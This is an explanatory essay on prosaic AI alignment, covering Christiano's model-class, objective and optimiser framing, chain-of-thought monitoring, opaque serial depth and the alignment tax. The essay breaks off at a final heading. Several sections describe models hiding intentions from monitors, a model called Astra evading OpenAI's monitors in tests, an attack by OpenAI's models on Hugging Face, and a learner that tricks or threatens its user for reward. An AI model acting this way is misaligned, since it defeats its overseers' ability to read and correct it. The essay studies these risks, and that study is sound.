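# Prosaic AI alignment: treating machine learning as a black box with a model class, an objective and an optimiser

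## What prosaic AI is and the three parts of a trained system

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their builders want. It is one part of AI safety, which also includes political work and anything else that makes harm less likely. It differs from containment, which restricts what a system can do without changing its aims.

Prosaic AI alignment is the branch of alignment research that studies how to align AI systems built with roughly the machine learning that exists now, assuming that more computing power and data will bring them to human ability and beyond. Paul Christiano, a theoretical computer scientist, named it in November 2016. He later ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI, and had moved to the Alignment Research Center by the time Filan (2021) interviewed him about the dangers of AI.

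Prosaic AI, as Christiano defines it, can replicate human behaviour, but building it reveals no fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. It also turns up no "unknown unknowns", meaning facts so unexpected that nobody had listed them as open questions. The builders still learn which of the known approaches works, and they fill in many details of design and training. The term doesn't limit how capable the system is, and Christiano worried most about superhuman systems.

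In 2016 Christiano thought that a large neural network coupled to simple mechanisms such as memory, combined with some variant of reinforcement learning, might be enough for general AI. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Reinforcement learning is a form of training by trial, error and reward. He put the chance that people would build general AI this way at above 10%. He argued that someone in 1990, pressed to write down a concrete way that such an AI might work, could easily have put 10–20% on the same ideas. The ideas had been known for decades, and he knew of no convincing argument against them.

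He gave a fuller case in 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, a podcast interview recorded while he worked there. Evolution produced human intelligence by a very crude search: try some genomes, keep the ones whose organisms reproduce best, vary them a little, and repeat. Machine learning also searches for things that score well, so with enough computing power it ought to reach human-level intelligence too. On what Christiano called a naive analogy, that would take about 10²⁰ times as much computing power as the experiments of the day used.

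One objection is that evolution had a whole planet to work with and no simulation could be as rich. Christiano's answer was that most of the complexity an animal has to cope with comes from other organisms, and a simulation can reproduce that by letting its agents interact. He was less confident about traits that are useful only over a lifetime. To find a good design for curiosity, for example, the search has to run whole lifetimes for each design it tests, so a crude search might never find one with a practical amount of computing power. The argument therefore makes it hard to maintain that known techniques could never produce general intelligence, but it doesn't establish when they might do so, and it leaves almost entirely open how much computing power they would need.

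### Model class, objective and optimiser

In the same interview Christiano took the basic technique apart. Somebody defines an objective, defines a very broad class of models, and then optimises over that class until something scores well. A model here is just a function: an input goes in, an output comes out. The model class is the set of functions that training can choose from, and for a neural network every setting of the weights gives one member of the set. The objective is the score that training pushes up or down, together with the data or feedback behind the score. The optimiser is the procedure that searches the class. With M for the model class, L for the scoring rule and D for the data, training looks like this:

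f = Opt(M, L, D), where f belongs to M and L(f, D) is good.

The examples in D come from a training distribution, which is the range of situations that training covers and how often each one occurs. The formula leaves out everything else about f, including what f does with inputs unlike those in D.

All three parts appear in an example small enough to work by hand. The models are y = wx, where w is a single weight, and the data are two points: y should be 2 when x is 1, and 4 when x is 2. Each model is scored by its squared error, so lower is better. On the first point the model predicts w, so the error is (w − 2)². On the second it predicts 2w, so the error is (2w − 4)², or 4(w − 2)². The total, called the loss, is 5(w − 2)².

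Gradient descent, the standard optimiser in machine learning, computes the slope of the loss and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In this example the slope is 10(w − 2). If the weight starts at 0, the slope is −20, and a step size of 0.05 moves the weight up by 0.05 × 20, to 1. The slope there is −10, so the next move is half as long and ends at 1.5. Each further step halves the remaining distance to 2. The loss goes from 20 to 5 to 1.25 and keeps falling but never reaches zero, so gradient descent returns a good model but not necessarily the best one.

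The model class in this example is the set of straight lines through the origin, the objective is the squared error on the two points, and the optimiser is gradient descent with a step of 0.05. Changing any of them changes the outcome. If the class contains only flat lines, y = c, the best any optimiser can do is c = 3, with a loss of 2. If the objective uses the points (1,3) and (2,6) instead, the same procedure converges to w = 3. With the original points and a step of 0.3, the weight goes from 0 to 6, then to −6, then to 18, and continues to diverge, even though the class contains a line that fits both points exactly.

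Large networks go through the same procedure with billions of weights instead of one. The source of the score varies more. In supervised learning, the data are inputs paired with the right answers, as in the example above. In reinforcement learning, the model acts and receives a number called the reward, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. Nobody can write out this data in advance, because the model's own actions partly determine which situations it meets. Pretraining is the long first stage of training a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of writing. Later training adapts it to its job. Pretraining has the form of supervised learning, with the text itself supplying the answers.

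Two systems with the same model class and optimiser can turn out very different if their objectives differ. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Christiano contrasts two ways of training an AI to run a company, which could both use the same network. One rewards the AI whenever profits are high, however it achieved them. The other rewards a decision only when an overseer, the person or system that supplies the feedback, understands why it is good.

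The best-known proposals for aligning prosaic AI mostly work on the objective too. AISafety.info's *What is prosaic alignment?* lists debate, imitation of humans, preference learning, and iterated distillation and amplification as examples. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge, whose verdict is the score. Imitation scores a model on how closely it matches what a person would do. Preference learning bases the score on what people say or show they prefer. In amplification, a human does the scoring with help from several copies of the current AI. None of these depends on a particular kind of network, which partly explains why people have felt able to start working on them before anyone knows what the final systems will look like.

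### Training as a search with a test

Hjalmar Wijk's *Tabooing 'Agent' for Prosaic Alignment* (2019) gives an even simpler description. Wijk wanted to state the alignment problem without relying on words such as "agency" and "goals", for readers who were uneasy about the usual accounts of them. He starts from the premise that people understand very little about intelligence but have a lot of "dumb" compute, and that prosaic AI development uses the compute to get around the ignorance. His version has a space of models large enough to contain the general problem solvers that people want (the model class), a search criterion that they can test (the objective), and a search process that uses compute until it finds a model that meets the criterion (the optimiser).

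He then replaces the search process with about the crudest one imaginable. It draws models at random from a prior, a fixed set of odds over the model space, and stops at the first one that passes a yes-or-no test. The chance that it returns a particular passing model f is

P(f) / (the sum of P over all the models that pass),

where P(f) is the prior probability of f. Failing models have no chance at all.

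The line-fitting problem shows how this works. Suppose w can only be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, with equal odds, and the test is a loss of 5 or less on the two data points. Then 1, 2 and 3 pass, and the search returns each of them a third of the time. If w = 1 is instead twice as likely as each other value to begin with, the same three values pass, but the search returns w = 1 half the time. The prior therefore determines the odds among the models that pass the test. Real optimisers do not draw at random, but they too have an inductive bias, a tendency to find some models rather than others that score equally well. An advantage of Wijk's version is that it makes this bias explicit, whereas the bare formula for training leaves it implicit in the optimiser.

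It also shows how much searching a test requires. Wijk regards a criterion as feasible if people can gather the data to specify it and can reasonably expect to find a passing model with the compute they have. In the earlier example with equal odds, if the test requires a loss of exactly zero, only w = 2 passes, and the search needs five draws on average. For a demanding test over an enormous space, the search could require more compute than anyone has. Even a feasible test checks the model in only a small fraction of the situations where it will later be used.

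Wijk describes what to expect as the tests become more demanding. With no test, the search returns a random model that does random things. With a very demanding test on a small data set and a prior that hardly favours simple models, the model overfits, passing the test but doing something stupid with new inputs. A test and a prior well suited to one limited task produce a model that does the task and fails harmlessly outside it. Wijk placed the machine learning systems that worked well in 2019 roughly in this category. Tests of broad ability, with a prior that favours simple and general solutions, should produce fewer failures overall, but they risk a worse kind, in which the model competently pursues something nobody intended in a new situation. Following Christiano, Wijk calls such failures malign and the random or stupid ones benign.

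He therefore defines prosaic AI alignment as the attempt to prevent malign failures from ever happening, even as people try to get rid of benign ones. He thinks this is difficult mainly because the changes that make a model generalise robustly look very similar to those that make malign failure possible.

This emphasis differs from Christiano's. Wijk's test checks whether a model acts correctly, so most of his argument assumes that somebody can tell. Christiano worries at least as much about cases where nobody can. In the 80,000 Hours interview he imagines an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with an argument about physics that no human can follow. With no known correct answer to check the design against, the overseer can either approve it and hope, or refuse it and lose whatever good the AI might have done. Wijk does touch on this when he says that human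 judgement may be the bottleneck in a search criterion, but his definition alone might suggest that alignment is entirely about unfamiliar situations, when some of the difficulty also arises in familiar ones.

In the discussion under Wijk's post, one reader suggested replacing "model" with "algorithm", because "model" hints to many people that the result of training is trying to represent its problem faithfully. The three-part description doesn't support that, because it requires only that a model score well on the objective.

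### Two meanings of "black box"

Calling machine learning a black box can mean that nobody knows what computation a model's weights carry out, even though the weights themselves can be read. It can also mean that a researcher chooses to reason about a component only through a stated guarantee on its behaviour, whether or not anyone understands its inner workings.

A researcher can treat a system as a black box even when they understand it. The model y = wx has one weight with an obvious meaning, but one can still treat the optimiser as a black box and assume only that it returns some w with a loss below 0.01. That loss puts w within 0.045 of 2, so the prediction at x = 10 must fall within 0.45 of 20, whether w came from gradient descent, random draws or a lucky guess. This bound depends on the model class. If the class also contained curves, the same loss on the same two points would guarantee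 nothing about x = 10. Conversely, a researcher may choose not to treat a network as a black box even though nobody understands it, and spend years trying to read its weights.

Iterated amplification applies the method to alignment. As Christiano explains it to 80,000 Hours, training starts with a weak AI and a human who is smarter than it and can therefore oversee it. As the AI improves, the human takes on several copies of it as assistants, in the hope that together they stay ahead of the AI in training. The analysis has two steps. The first is to find a way to train an aligned AI, given an overseer smarter than the AI. The second is to ask whether a human working with several aligned copies is a good enough overseer for the next round. Nobody needs to look inside the network to answer that, because the first step has already guaranteed that the copies are aligned.

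The argument can be no stronger than the guarantee it relies on. Christiano acknowledged that the training step must both produce good scores on the training distribution and keep the AI from behaving very badly elsewhere. He saw no fundamental reason why that should be impossible, but he thought it looked really hard.

### Today's systems, and a looser use of the word

The leading AI systems of 2026 fit Christiano's definition well, judging by how their developers describe the training. They are very large neural networks, pretrained on text and other data and then trained further, much of it through reinforcement learning. The mechanisms around the network are simple, as he had in mind. They include attention, which lets a network weigh some parts of its input more heavily than others, and a written workspace for intermediate reasoning. A large share of what current systems can do comes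 from first learning to predict human writing, whereas in 2016 Christiano expected reinforcement learning to take a prosaic system past human level. Whether anything since then counts as a fundamentally new idea about intelligence is a matter of judgement, but it would be a stretch to call pretraining one, since it is a familiar kind of prediction on a vast scale.

Partly because of this fit, many people now call any experiment on a current model "prosaic alignment". AISafety.info keeps to the original definition and adds that such research is often concrete and empirical, since people can try proposed techniques on existing AI systems. The looser use only partly overlaps with the original. A purely theoretical argument about whether honest debaters beat dishonest ones is prosaic in Christiano's sense, although it involves no experiment. A patch that stops one chatbot from giving one kind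 of bad answer is prosaic only in the loose sense, unless there is reason to think it would still work in a much more capable successor.

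## Why the architecture can be left unspecified, and where it cannot

Christiano's 2016 picture of a prosaic system left open most of the system's architecture (its design), including how many layers the network would have, what its memory would look like and what form its intermediate reasoning would take. He thought people could still usefully work on aligning such a system, and his argument has three premises. Alignment proposals depend only weakly on the details of the design. Nobody yet has a proposal that works for even one set of details, so finding one comes first. Learning the details early would speed the work up only by a limited factor.

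### Weak dependence, and the missing first method

He meant the details that people would learn while building the system: architectures, optimisation strategies, tricks for steadying a noisy training signal, and auxiliary objectives. An auxiliary objective is an extra score that helps a model learn, as when a game-playing system also has to predict the next frame.

Debate shows why an alignment proposal might not depend on the details of the architecture. It needs only systems that can argue and an optimiser that makes them better at persuading the judge. A researcher can study whether a dishonest debater could beat an honest one without knowing how many layers the networks have. The same goes for iterated amplification, where the argument starts from a guarantee about the training step. If someone swaps in a better network, the guarantee must hold for that network too, but the reasoning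 that builds on it stays the same.

Christiano made this claim about most details, not all. He accepted that research might one day reach a point where the details become critically important. He said the most likely exceptions were large-scale architectural decisions, and that there are far fewer of those to consider.

Christiano's premise about the missing method was that in 2016 no proposal was ready to use, even if its inventor could pick the AI's details to suit it. He thought that finding one would be a big accomplishment, even if it didn't work for every possible design. Only then would it make sense to ask how sensitive the method was to the details. He thought that having the finished AI to hand might let researchers work several times more efficiently, but wouldn't take them from having no idea how to proceed to understanding the problem.

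Ten years later, there is some evidence on this. Researchers now know a lot about the design of leading systems, so if ignorance of the design had been the main obstacle, one would expect a method to have turned up by now. But *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) summarises an interview in which Christiano gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. In his public lectures, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Christiano is no more hopeful about the available remedies for models that cheat to get high scores. This is roughly what one would expect from the premise, although it would also be true if no prosaic method existed.

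### What knowing the design in advance is worth

For the last premise Christiano took the case least favourable to starting early. Suppose that every possible design needs its own solution and that nothing learned on one helps with another. Let p be the probability of the likeliest design. Researchers who don't know the true design can still put all their hours into the likeliest one, and with probability p those hours turn out to be useful. So on average an uninformed hour is worth at least p times an informed one, which means that

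(value of an informed hour) / (value of an uninformed hour) ≤ 1/p.

If the likeliest design has a 25% chance of being used, knowing in advance which design will be used speeds the work up at most fourfold, because 100 hours spent on the likeliest design without that knowledge yield 25 useful hours on average. If the chance is 50%, the speedup is at most twofold. Any lesson that carries over from one design to another reduces the speedup further.

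Working without knowing the design loses a factor of four, which is significant, but waiting loses more. Ten years of such work, at 25% of the value of informed work, is worth at least two and a half years of informed work on average, while a team that waits those ten years for the design has produced no work at all.

The bound holds only for the average, and a team that wants a method ready for every possible design may need far more than 1/p times the effort. Suppose there are sixteen possible designs, one with a probability of 25% and fifteen with 5% each, and each needs 100 hours of work. A team that knows the design finishes in 100 hours. A team that doesn't know it has a 25% chance of success after 100 hours, which is the fourfold loss that the formula allows, but it needs 1,600 hours to cover every design. If one failure could be a catastrophe, the 1,600 hours may be the relevant figure.

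The bound also depends on how finely one divides the possible designs. If a design includes the exact number of layers, even the likeliest design has a tiny probability and 1/p is enormous, so the bound is informative only for coarse choices, such as whether a system reasons in words. Weak dependence justifies considering only coarse choices. If the many small details don't matter, only a few large decisions remain, and the likeliest option among a few can't be very improbable.

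The most serious limit is that the true design has to be one that someone has already thought of. Suppose a researcher gives the likeliest design a 25% chance among known designs, but there is a 60% chance that the true design is one nobody has thought of. The likeliest design's real probability is then 0.4 × 25%, or 10%, and the maximum speedup from knowing the truth rises from a factor of four to a factor of ten. Christiano's definition partly avoids this problem, because developing prosaic AI reveals no unknown unknowns, but the factor of four then applies only if AI is in fact prosaic. If the chance of that is only 10%, the bottom of Christiano's estimate, and the likeliest design has a 25% chance within it, work on that design is useful in 2.5% of cases, and knowing the truth could speed up the work by up to a factor of forty.

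### If AI turns out otherwise

He therefore needed reasons to think the work would still be worth doing if AI turned out not to be prosaic. One is that any advanced AI will probably use many of the same techniques, so researchers will still have to deal with whatever makes those techniques hard to align. Another is that people make better progress when they work with a concrete model, even when they are sure the real thing will differ from it in at least one important way.

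The remaining reason is timing. Christiano guessed that an hour of alignment work matters perhaps ten times as much if AI arrives within fifteen years as it does if AI arrives later, because other people will have done more work by the later date. AI that arrives soon is also much more likely to be built from known techniques. If the chance of early arrival is only 20%, the early case has a weight of 0.2 × 10 = 2 and the late case has a weight of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so about 70% of the value of an hour's work comes from the early case.

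By Christiano's own estimate, this part of the argument has held up. Patel reports that Christiano now sees a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, a superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year. This is one person's forecast, but if it is even roughly right, AI is arriving within the fifteen years.

In *A possible stance for AI control research* ("AI control" means roughly what people now call alignment), Christiano considers a defence of more abstract research. Some theory may have to be developed one step at a time, so a larger community couldn't catch up later by adding people. He answers that even an extreme version of this would only cancel the larger community's advantage in size. If AI is far off, future researchers will still have more years and better tools.

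The same essay considers an objection from the history of expert systems, which were once a leading approach to AI. An expert system is a program that applies rules, such as "if these symptoms, then this disease", which engineers write down after questioning specialists. According to the objection, someone who reasoned as Christiano does would have spent those years working on aligning expert systems, and that work would do little good today.

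The example gave Christiano the opposite intuition. He thought even a pessimist at the time should have given methods of that kind about a 10% chance of scaling far past human level, which is a lot when the stakes are so high. He also doubted that abstract research would have done better. Both it and research on expert systems rest on assumptions that fit today's systems badly, and he rated them about equally relevant. He thought a ten-year head start on foundations would be easy to make up now, whereas ten years of work in the 1970s would have been invaluable if the problem had become pressing in the 1980s. He said he didn't know which of these judgements his critics rejected.

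This is a good defence of the bet, given the odds when people would have had to make it, but it gives less reason to hope that the work itself will last. How much would have lasted depends on what the researchers chose to study. A procedure for checking hand-written rules one at a time is useless for a network that contains no such rules. An account of how to judge a machine's advice when the specialist can't verify it would have carried over almost unchanged, because it doesn't depend on how the machine arrives at the advice.

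### Models that reason in readable text

The hardest test of weak dependence has been chain-of-thought monitoring, a safety method that became prominent long after 2016. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers. A monitor, usually another AI system, can read this text and flag signs that the model intends to misbehave. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why this can work, starting from the architecture.

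Nearly all leading systems are built on the transformer, a type of network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, information passes up through a fixed stack of layers. It can get from a late layer back to an early one only through the token the model has just written, which goes in again at the bottom. A transformer therefore has to write down intermediate results when a problem needs more consecutive steps than one pass through the layers can perform. Suppose a model has 100 layers, each layer can do one step of a calculation, and a problem takes 1,000 steps, each of which needs the result of the one before. The model has to go through the stack at least ten times, using the text to carry the intermediate result from each pass to the next.

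Whether people can understand what a model writes depends on training. Models learn from human text to use words more or less as people do, and so far they mostly still do. A model may also write out its reasoning on easier problems, when it doesn't need to, but Korbak and colleagues regard this habit as a much less robust basis for monitoring than necessity. They leave open whether the most serious harms all require hard reasoning. They also grant that a model could write down the innocent part of its reasoning and leave out the incriminating part.

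Korbak and colleagues describe several ways in which developers could lose access to a model's reasoning, and most of them involve the objective. Training that rewards only correct final answers does nothing in particular to keep the reasoning in legible English, so the text may become less legible as developers do more of it. Scoring the chain of thought directly is riskier. If a developer penalises a model whenever the monitor finds a bad intention in its reasoning, the model can improve its score equally by dropping the intention or by no longer writing it down. Korbak and colleagues cite Bowen Baker and colleagues (March 2025), who warn that such training may make the text reflect the model's actual decisions less faithfully. Developers can also create this pressure indirectly. If they use a monitor to find and repair faults in their training tasks, they may, over many training runs,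 select models whose reasoning gets past the monitor.

None of this undermines Christiano's premise, because a researcher who describes a system by its model class, objective and optimiser can say exactly what changed. The remaining threat is latent reasoning, an architectural change in which the model passes intermediate results back to itself as lists of numbers instead of words, and may not need to write anything down. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) makes the same division between changes to the rewards and latent reasoning.

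*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), by Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind, introduces a way to measure the architectural part by itself. Opaque serial depth is roughly the length of the longest path through a model's computation that doesn't pass through anything people can interpret. In an ordinary transformer, it's proportional to the number of layers.

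It is hard to define what counts as interpretable. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) count a point in the computation as interpretable if the model first learned to produce human-understandable material there, nobody has since added outputs that lack such meaning, and nobody has altered the model to read the outputs as some other kind of data. Anyone who knows the architecture, the training recipe and how the developer plans to run the model can then work out the depth before training starts. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't change the result, even if it makes the text illegible in practice. Sheffield and colleagues found that the depth of models with public weights has grown slowly, mostly in line with the number of layers. They expect that to continue for standard transformers, but some latent-reasoning designs could increase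 the depth greatly.

The opaque depth of a less familiar design can be open to dispute. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) gives figures for a model that works on a block of text over repeated steps, based on 48 steps. Its opaque depth is about 1.1 times that of a comparable ordinary model if the intermediate versions of the text count as interpretable, and roughly 48 times if they don't. Working out the depth therefore requires finding out what the intermediate versions mean, as well as knowing which components the model has.

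OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 made this a practical question. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model ...* (Kahn, 2026) describes the model's use of recurrent depth, in which information goes through the same block of layers more than once before the model writes a token. In the example above, a model that runs its 100 layers twice can do 200 steps between tokens, so the 1,000-step problem takes five passes instead of ten and leaves about half as many written traces, and with enough loops it would leave none.

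Developers have a strong reason to use the technique, because looped models matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power in studies Kahn cites. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replying that the depth of computation in Astra is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Several experts Kahn spoke to worried less about Astra than about the precedent, since other companies could take the method much further.

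OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. Most of the evidence comes from tests that pushed Astra to evade OpenAI's monitors, which it sometimes did. OpenAI saw no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions in its alignment evaluations. As recently as March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* had presented this lack of control as reassuring.

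The decline has causes besides the looped layers, and the overview doesn't attribute all of it to them. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) found that some architectural changes improve a model's reasoning without written steps, but so does better text prediction in the pretrained model. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over what it writes. Pachocki and colleagues expect monitoring to become harder as models get more capable. On this evidence, it would become harder even if a developer never changed the architecture, though perhaps more slowly.

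The premise of weak dependence is accurate as a description of the proposals that Christiano had in mind. The rules of debate and amplification don't require anyone to read a model's private reasoning. Christiano also made an exception for large-scale architectural decisions, and whether a system reasons in words is clearly one of these, with few options to consider. If a researcher thinks text-based reasoning is 50% likely, knowing the answer in advance would at most double the value of the work.

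The premise is false as a description of what developers now rely on. OpenAI monitors chains of thought when it runs Astra internally, and Kahn reports that investigators could piece together the July attack by OpenAI's models on the company Hugging Face largely because they could read what the models had written. Safety arguments that rely on such monitoring depend strongly on the architecture. But if the exception were stretched to cover every counterexample, the premise would mean only that architecture doesn't matter except where it does. A measure like that of Sheffield and colleagues helps prevent this, because people can use it to tell before training which designs fall under the exception.

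The 1/p argument also treats the design as an unknown fact about the future, but developers choose it. Korbak and colleagues want developers to consider how their design choices affect monitoring, and Sheffield and colleagues want them to track and report the opaque depth of their models. If such efforts succeed, they will help researchers choose which method to prepare and make that method more likely to fit the architecture developers use.

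### Is "machine learning" too broad a category?

Steven Byrnes studies the safety of AI that would work like the human brain. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he agrees that such AI would be a kind of machine learning, but he calls machine learning "a very big category" and holds that the differences within it are hugely important for alignment.

Byrnes's earlier essay *My AGI Threat Model* describes the design he expects. A world model predicts what will happen, a value function rates the things the world model has concepts for, and a planner looks for actions whose predicted results rate well. Separate code supplies rewards, which gradually adjust the value function. All the learned parts keep changing while the system is in use. Byrnes classifies this design as actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning. He thinks its safety problems would resemble those of MuZero, a game-playing program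 that plans with a learned model, more than those of a language model.

Byrnes is most worried by a difference in where language models and brain-like systems get their competent behaviour. A language model does something skilful almost entirely because a person would have written something similar in similar circumstances. A brain-like system would do it because the action was part of a plan, which it would want to carry out because of its present and past rewards. It would learn what people do by watching them, but that alone would not make it want to do the same. It would therefore lack the decency that language models pick up from human text, and Byrnes expects that by default it would treat people as one more mechanism to exploit. He also expects a return of failures in which a system follows its instructions literally but defeats their purpose, because engineers would have to write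 the reward function in code.

If Byrnes is right, the good behaviour of today's language models is not evidence about a system that learned without imitation. But the best reply to him is that most of what he describes is a difference in the objective, with reward in place of imitation. His argument about language models supports this reading. Developers increasingly train them on tasks with checkable answers, and he argues that this favours success by any means and should make people more worried about deception. On that argument, the danger can grow without any change to the network, so it can't come from the architecture.

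In 2016, Christiano also expected reinforcement learning to produce the systems that mattered, so brain-like AI is closer in this respect to his original problem than a language model trained mainly by imitation is. Byrnes grants in *My AGI Threat Model* that many existing alignment ideas already apply to brain-like designs, perhaps with light modifications, but says nobody has a viable plan.

The reply doesn't deal with learning during use. A guarantee that training returned a good model covers only that model, and a system that keeps adjusting its values soon has different ones. Byrnes imagines a machine that has been scrupulously helpful for seven years, reads a new book of philosophy, and stops valuing human lives above those of ants. A commenter on the essay doubted that the field was heading towards such a design. In the commenter's view, developers train a model once on enough variety,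 and it then learns new things from what it reads while its weights stay fixed. If so, a language model could change its mind in a similar way, and the problem would again apply across architectures. But testers can rerun a model with fixed weights from the same starting point as often as they like, which they can't do with a system that has rewritten its own weights.

Brain-like AI may also fall outside the prosaic assumption. Byrnes says it has yet to be invented, and expects a bigger shift than the adoption of transformers in language processing. If it depends on a new idea about how intelligence works, it is the design missing from the list. The 1/p bound is no reassurance in that case, and the value of present work would depend on which techniques the new design shares with the old ones.

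### When a detail can be ignored

These cases suggest a test. A detail of the design can be left open if every step of the argument that the system is safe still follows when we change that detail but keep the objective and the guarantee on the optimiser the same.

The argument for iterated amplification can leave the number of layers unspecified, because it uses only the guarantee that the trained copies are aligned. Recurrent depth matters for an argument that relies on a monitor reading the chain of thought. A developer can add loops without changing the objective, and it then no longer follows that the model had to write its reasoning down where the monitor could see it. The developer can repair the argument by adding a condition on the architecture, for example that no more than 200 steps of reasoning may pass between one written token and the next. The argument then covers every design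 that meets the condition, and the rest of the architecture can be left unspecified.

The test separates two changes in Byrnes's system that he discusses together. Replacing imitation with reward changes the objective, so a safety argument may well fail, but its failure would not be evidence about the architecture. Learning during use can leave the objective unchanged, but a guarantee about the system at the end of training no longer covers the system people are using.

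Keeping the guarantee fixed is itself a large assumption. Gradient descent may find a good model with one network and a poor one with another, and two networks that score equally well may have different inductive biases and so behave differently in new situations. An argument that passes the test may therefore still depend on the architecture through its guarantee, which researchers have to establish again for each new architecture.

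## What the assumption commits alignment research to

Under the prosaic assumption, AI advances through better optimisers, richer model classes and faster computers. Each improvement changes the system that a safety argument is about. If every improvement required a new idea about safety, alignment research would always lag behind, and most of the work done in advance would be wasted. An alignment method therefore has to keep working as these components improve, which rules out many methods that work well today.

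### Surviving progress

Christiano calls an alignment method scalable if it keeps working as models and optimisers improve, without new insights. Arbital's *Scalable AI control*, an essay from his blog, defines scalability with respect to a particular kind of progress, because AI doesn't advance along a single scale of ability. Christiano began with the kinds that are easy to foresee, such as faster computers and better optimisation. A method could still be scalable if it made future systems 1% harder to deploy, or if it needed a fixed amount of work for each new application. It is not scalable if it will need discoveries that nobody has made yet, or an amount of work that is large compared with AI research as a whole.

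The assumption rules out, as a lasting solution, any method that relies on the system's ignorance or weakness. Hiding the details of a safety test from a model works only until the model can guess them. A reviewer who catches every bad plan because the plans are short and clumsy will miss some once the plans become long and clever. Such measures may still be worth having for now.

There is a quick way to find this kind of dependence in a system that people train on a score. Christiano imagines progress continuing until the system literally picks the output with the highest reward. If r(x, y) is the reward for giving output y in situation x, the system in the limit is

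f(x) = the y with the largest r(x, y).

The designer then asks whether they would want that output. They can often answer without knowing anything about the network, because the formula contains only the objective. Christiano credited a similar way of thinking to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that mostly worked on more abstract theory.

Christiano applied this limit test to a learner whose user holds a button that delivers reward. The user asks for a task, the learner attempts it, and the user presses the button if the result is good. He thought this method would be fine for the systems of the time, except that they were not capable enough to make it worth the trouble.

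Suppose a learner has to plan a party, and the user scores the result out of 10. A poor plan earns 2, a good plan earns 8, and a plan that looks wonderful but will go wrong earns 9. Tricking or threatening the user into giving full marks earns 10. A weak learner can find only the poor plan and the good one, so it chooses the good one and the user is happy. A learner that plans better than the user can find the plan that only looks wonderful, and one that understands people well enough can trick or threaten the user. The scores are the same in all three cases, so the method worked with the weak learner only because it couldn't find the options that scored higher.

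The same learner would be very good at looking after itself. Christiano noted that if its income depended on planning parties, it would apply all its skill to throwing the most profitable party. He defined the control problem as ensuring that AI systems serve people's values about as well as they can serve anything else.

A method can also fail to scale because it stays safe but stops improving. Christiano's example is a car that learns by copying human drivers. People take some hundreds of milliseconds to react to brake lights, and a better learning algorithm would only copy that delay more accurately. At 30 metres per second, a car with a 300-millisecond delay travels nine metres before it starts to brake.

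The limit test assumes that reinforcement learning, broadly understood, remains the main way to build AI, and that people get no better at designing rewards. Christiano called the first assumption plausible but unlikely and the second implausible. He guessed at the time that doing nothing about AI control would be enough, because developers would learn to make AI do what they want by the time they could make it do anything.

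He assumed the worse case anyway, as a way of finding problems. He compared it to working on safety features for a car that is still being designed. The engineer can't stop work on the grounds that the finished car will surely include every reasonable precaution, because the precautions will be there only if somebody imagines the car without them. Similarly, a researcher who shows that the reward button fails in the limit is not predicting that anyone will connect one to a superhuman system.

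### The cost of alignment

In the slides *Scalable AI control*, which share the essay's title, Christiano (2017) takes whatever AI people know how to build as the benchmark. The goal is to build an aligned counterpart from the same ingredients that is nearly as efficient. As the ingredients improve, the counterpart should remain both aligned and nearly as efficient as the benchmark.

If researchers manage this, nobody has much reason to use the unaligned version. If they don't, developers have an incentive to skimp on alignment, and unaligned AI gains influence. People then face a legal and political problem whose difficulty depends on how close the researchers got.

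Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, uses the common term "alignment tax" for the extra time and other resources that safety requires. The size of this tax matters a lot when growth compounds. Suppose two companies start at the same size and reinvest what their AI systems earn. The first ignores safety and grows by 50% a year, while the second pays for safety and grows by 45%. After ten years, the first is about 1.4 times as large as the second. If safety instead cuts the second company's growth to 25%, the first ends up more than six times as large.

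Competitiveness rules out the simplest safety plan, which is to handicap powerful systems until people can keep control of them. Developers might all agree to this, but each could gain by breaking the agreement. Christiano worried that even a small number of defectors might quickly overtake the rest. Competitiveness also rules out any scheme that requires a person to understand and approve every action, if competitors' systems act thousands of times faster.

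*A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment* distinguishes competitiveness in resources from competitiveness in timing. A safe system might be available as soon as an unsafe one but need far more resources, or it might need the same resources but arrive years later. The post presents the delay as the greater concern.

One conjecture is that the best AI will need the best objectives and training environments as well as the best algorithms. If it is right, developers face a dilemma. They could train a system from scratch on a safe objective, such as winning debates, but it would be weaker than its rivals. Or they could train the strongest system possible and retrain it for debate, but that would mean creating an unsafe system first and then changing its aims.

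In the discussion under the post, Christiano proposed solving this by training an agent and a question-answerer together, so that at every stage the question-answerer has learned whatever the agent has learned. He said the extra computation needed depends on two empirical questions, which he illustrated with the strategy game StarCraft. The first is whether a network that plays the game and answers questions about it can be only slightly larger than one that just plays. The second is whether joint training can find such a network in only slightly more time. He thought the answer to both was probably yes.

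Developers have since moved closer to the approach the post warned about, pretraining models and then training them further. A later update in the discussion acknowledges that this has mostly gone better than expected, because pretrained language models turned out not to be agents with dangerous aims. That is somewhat reassuring about the pretrained model, but much less so about the effects of prolonged reinforcement learning.

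### What designers can change and test

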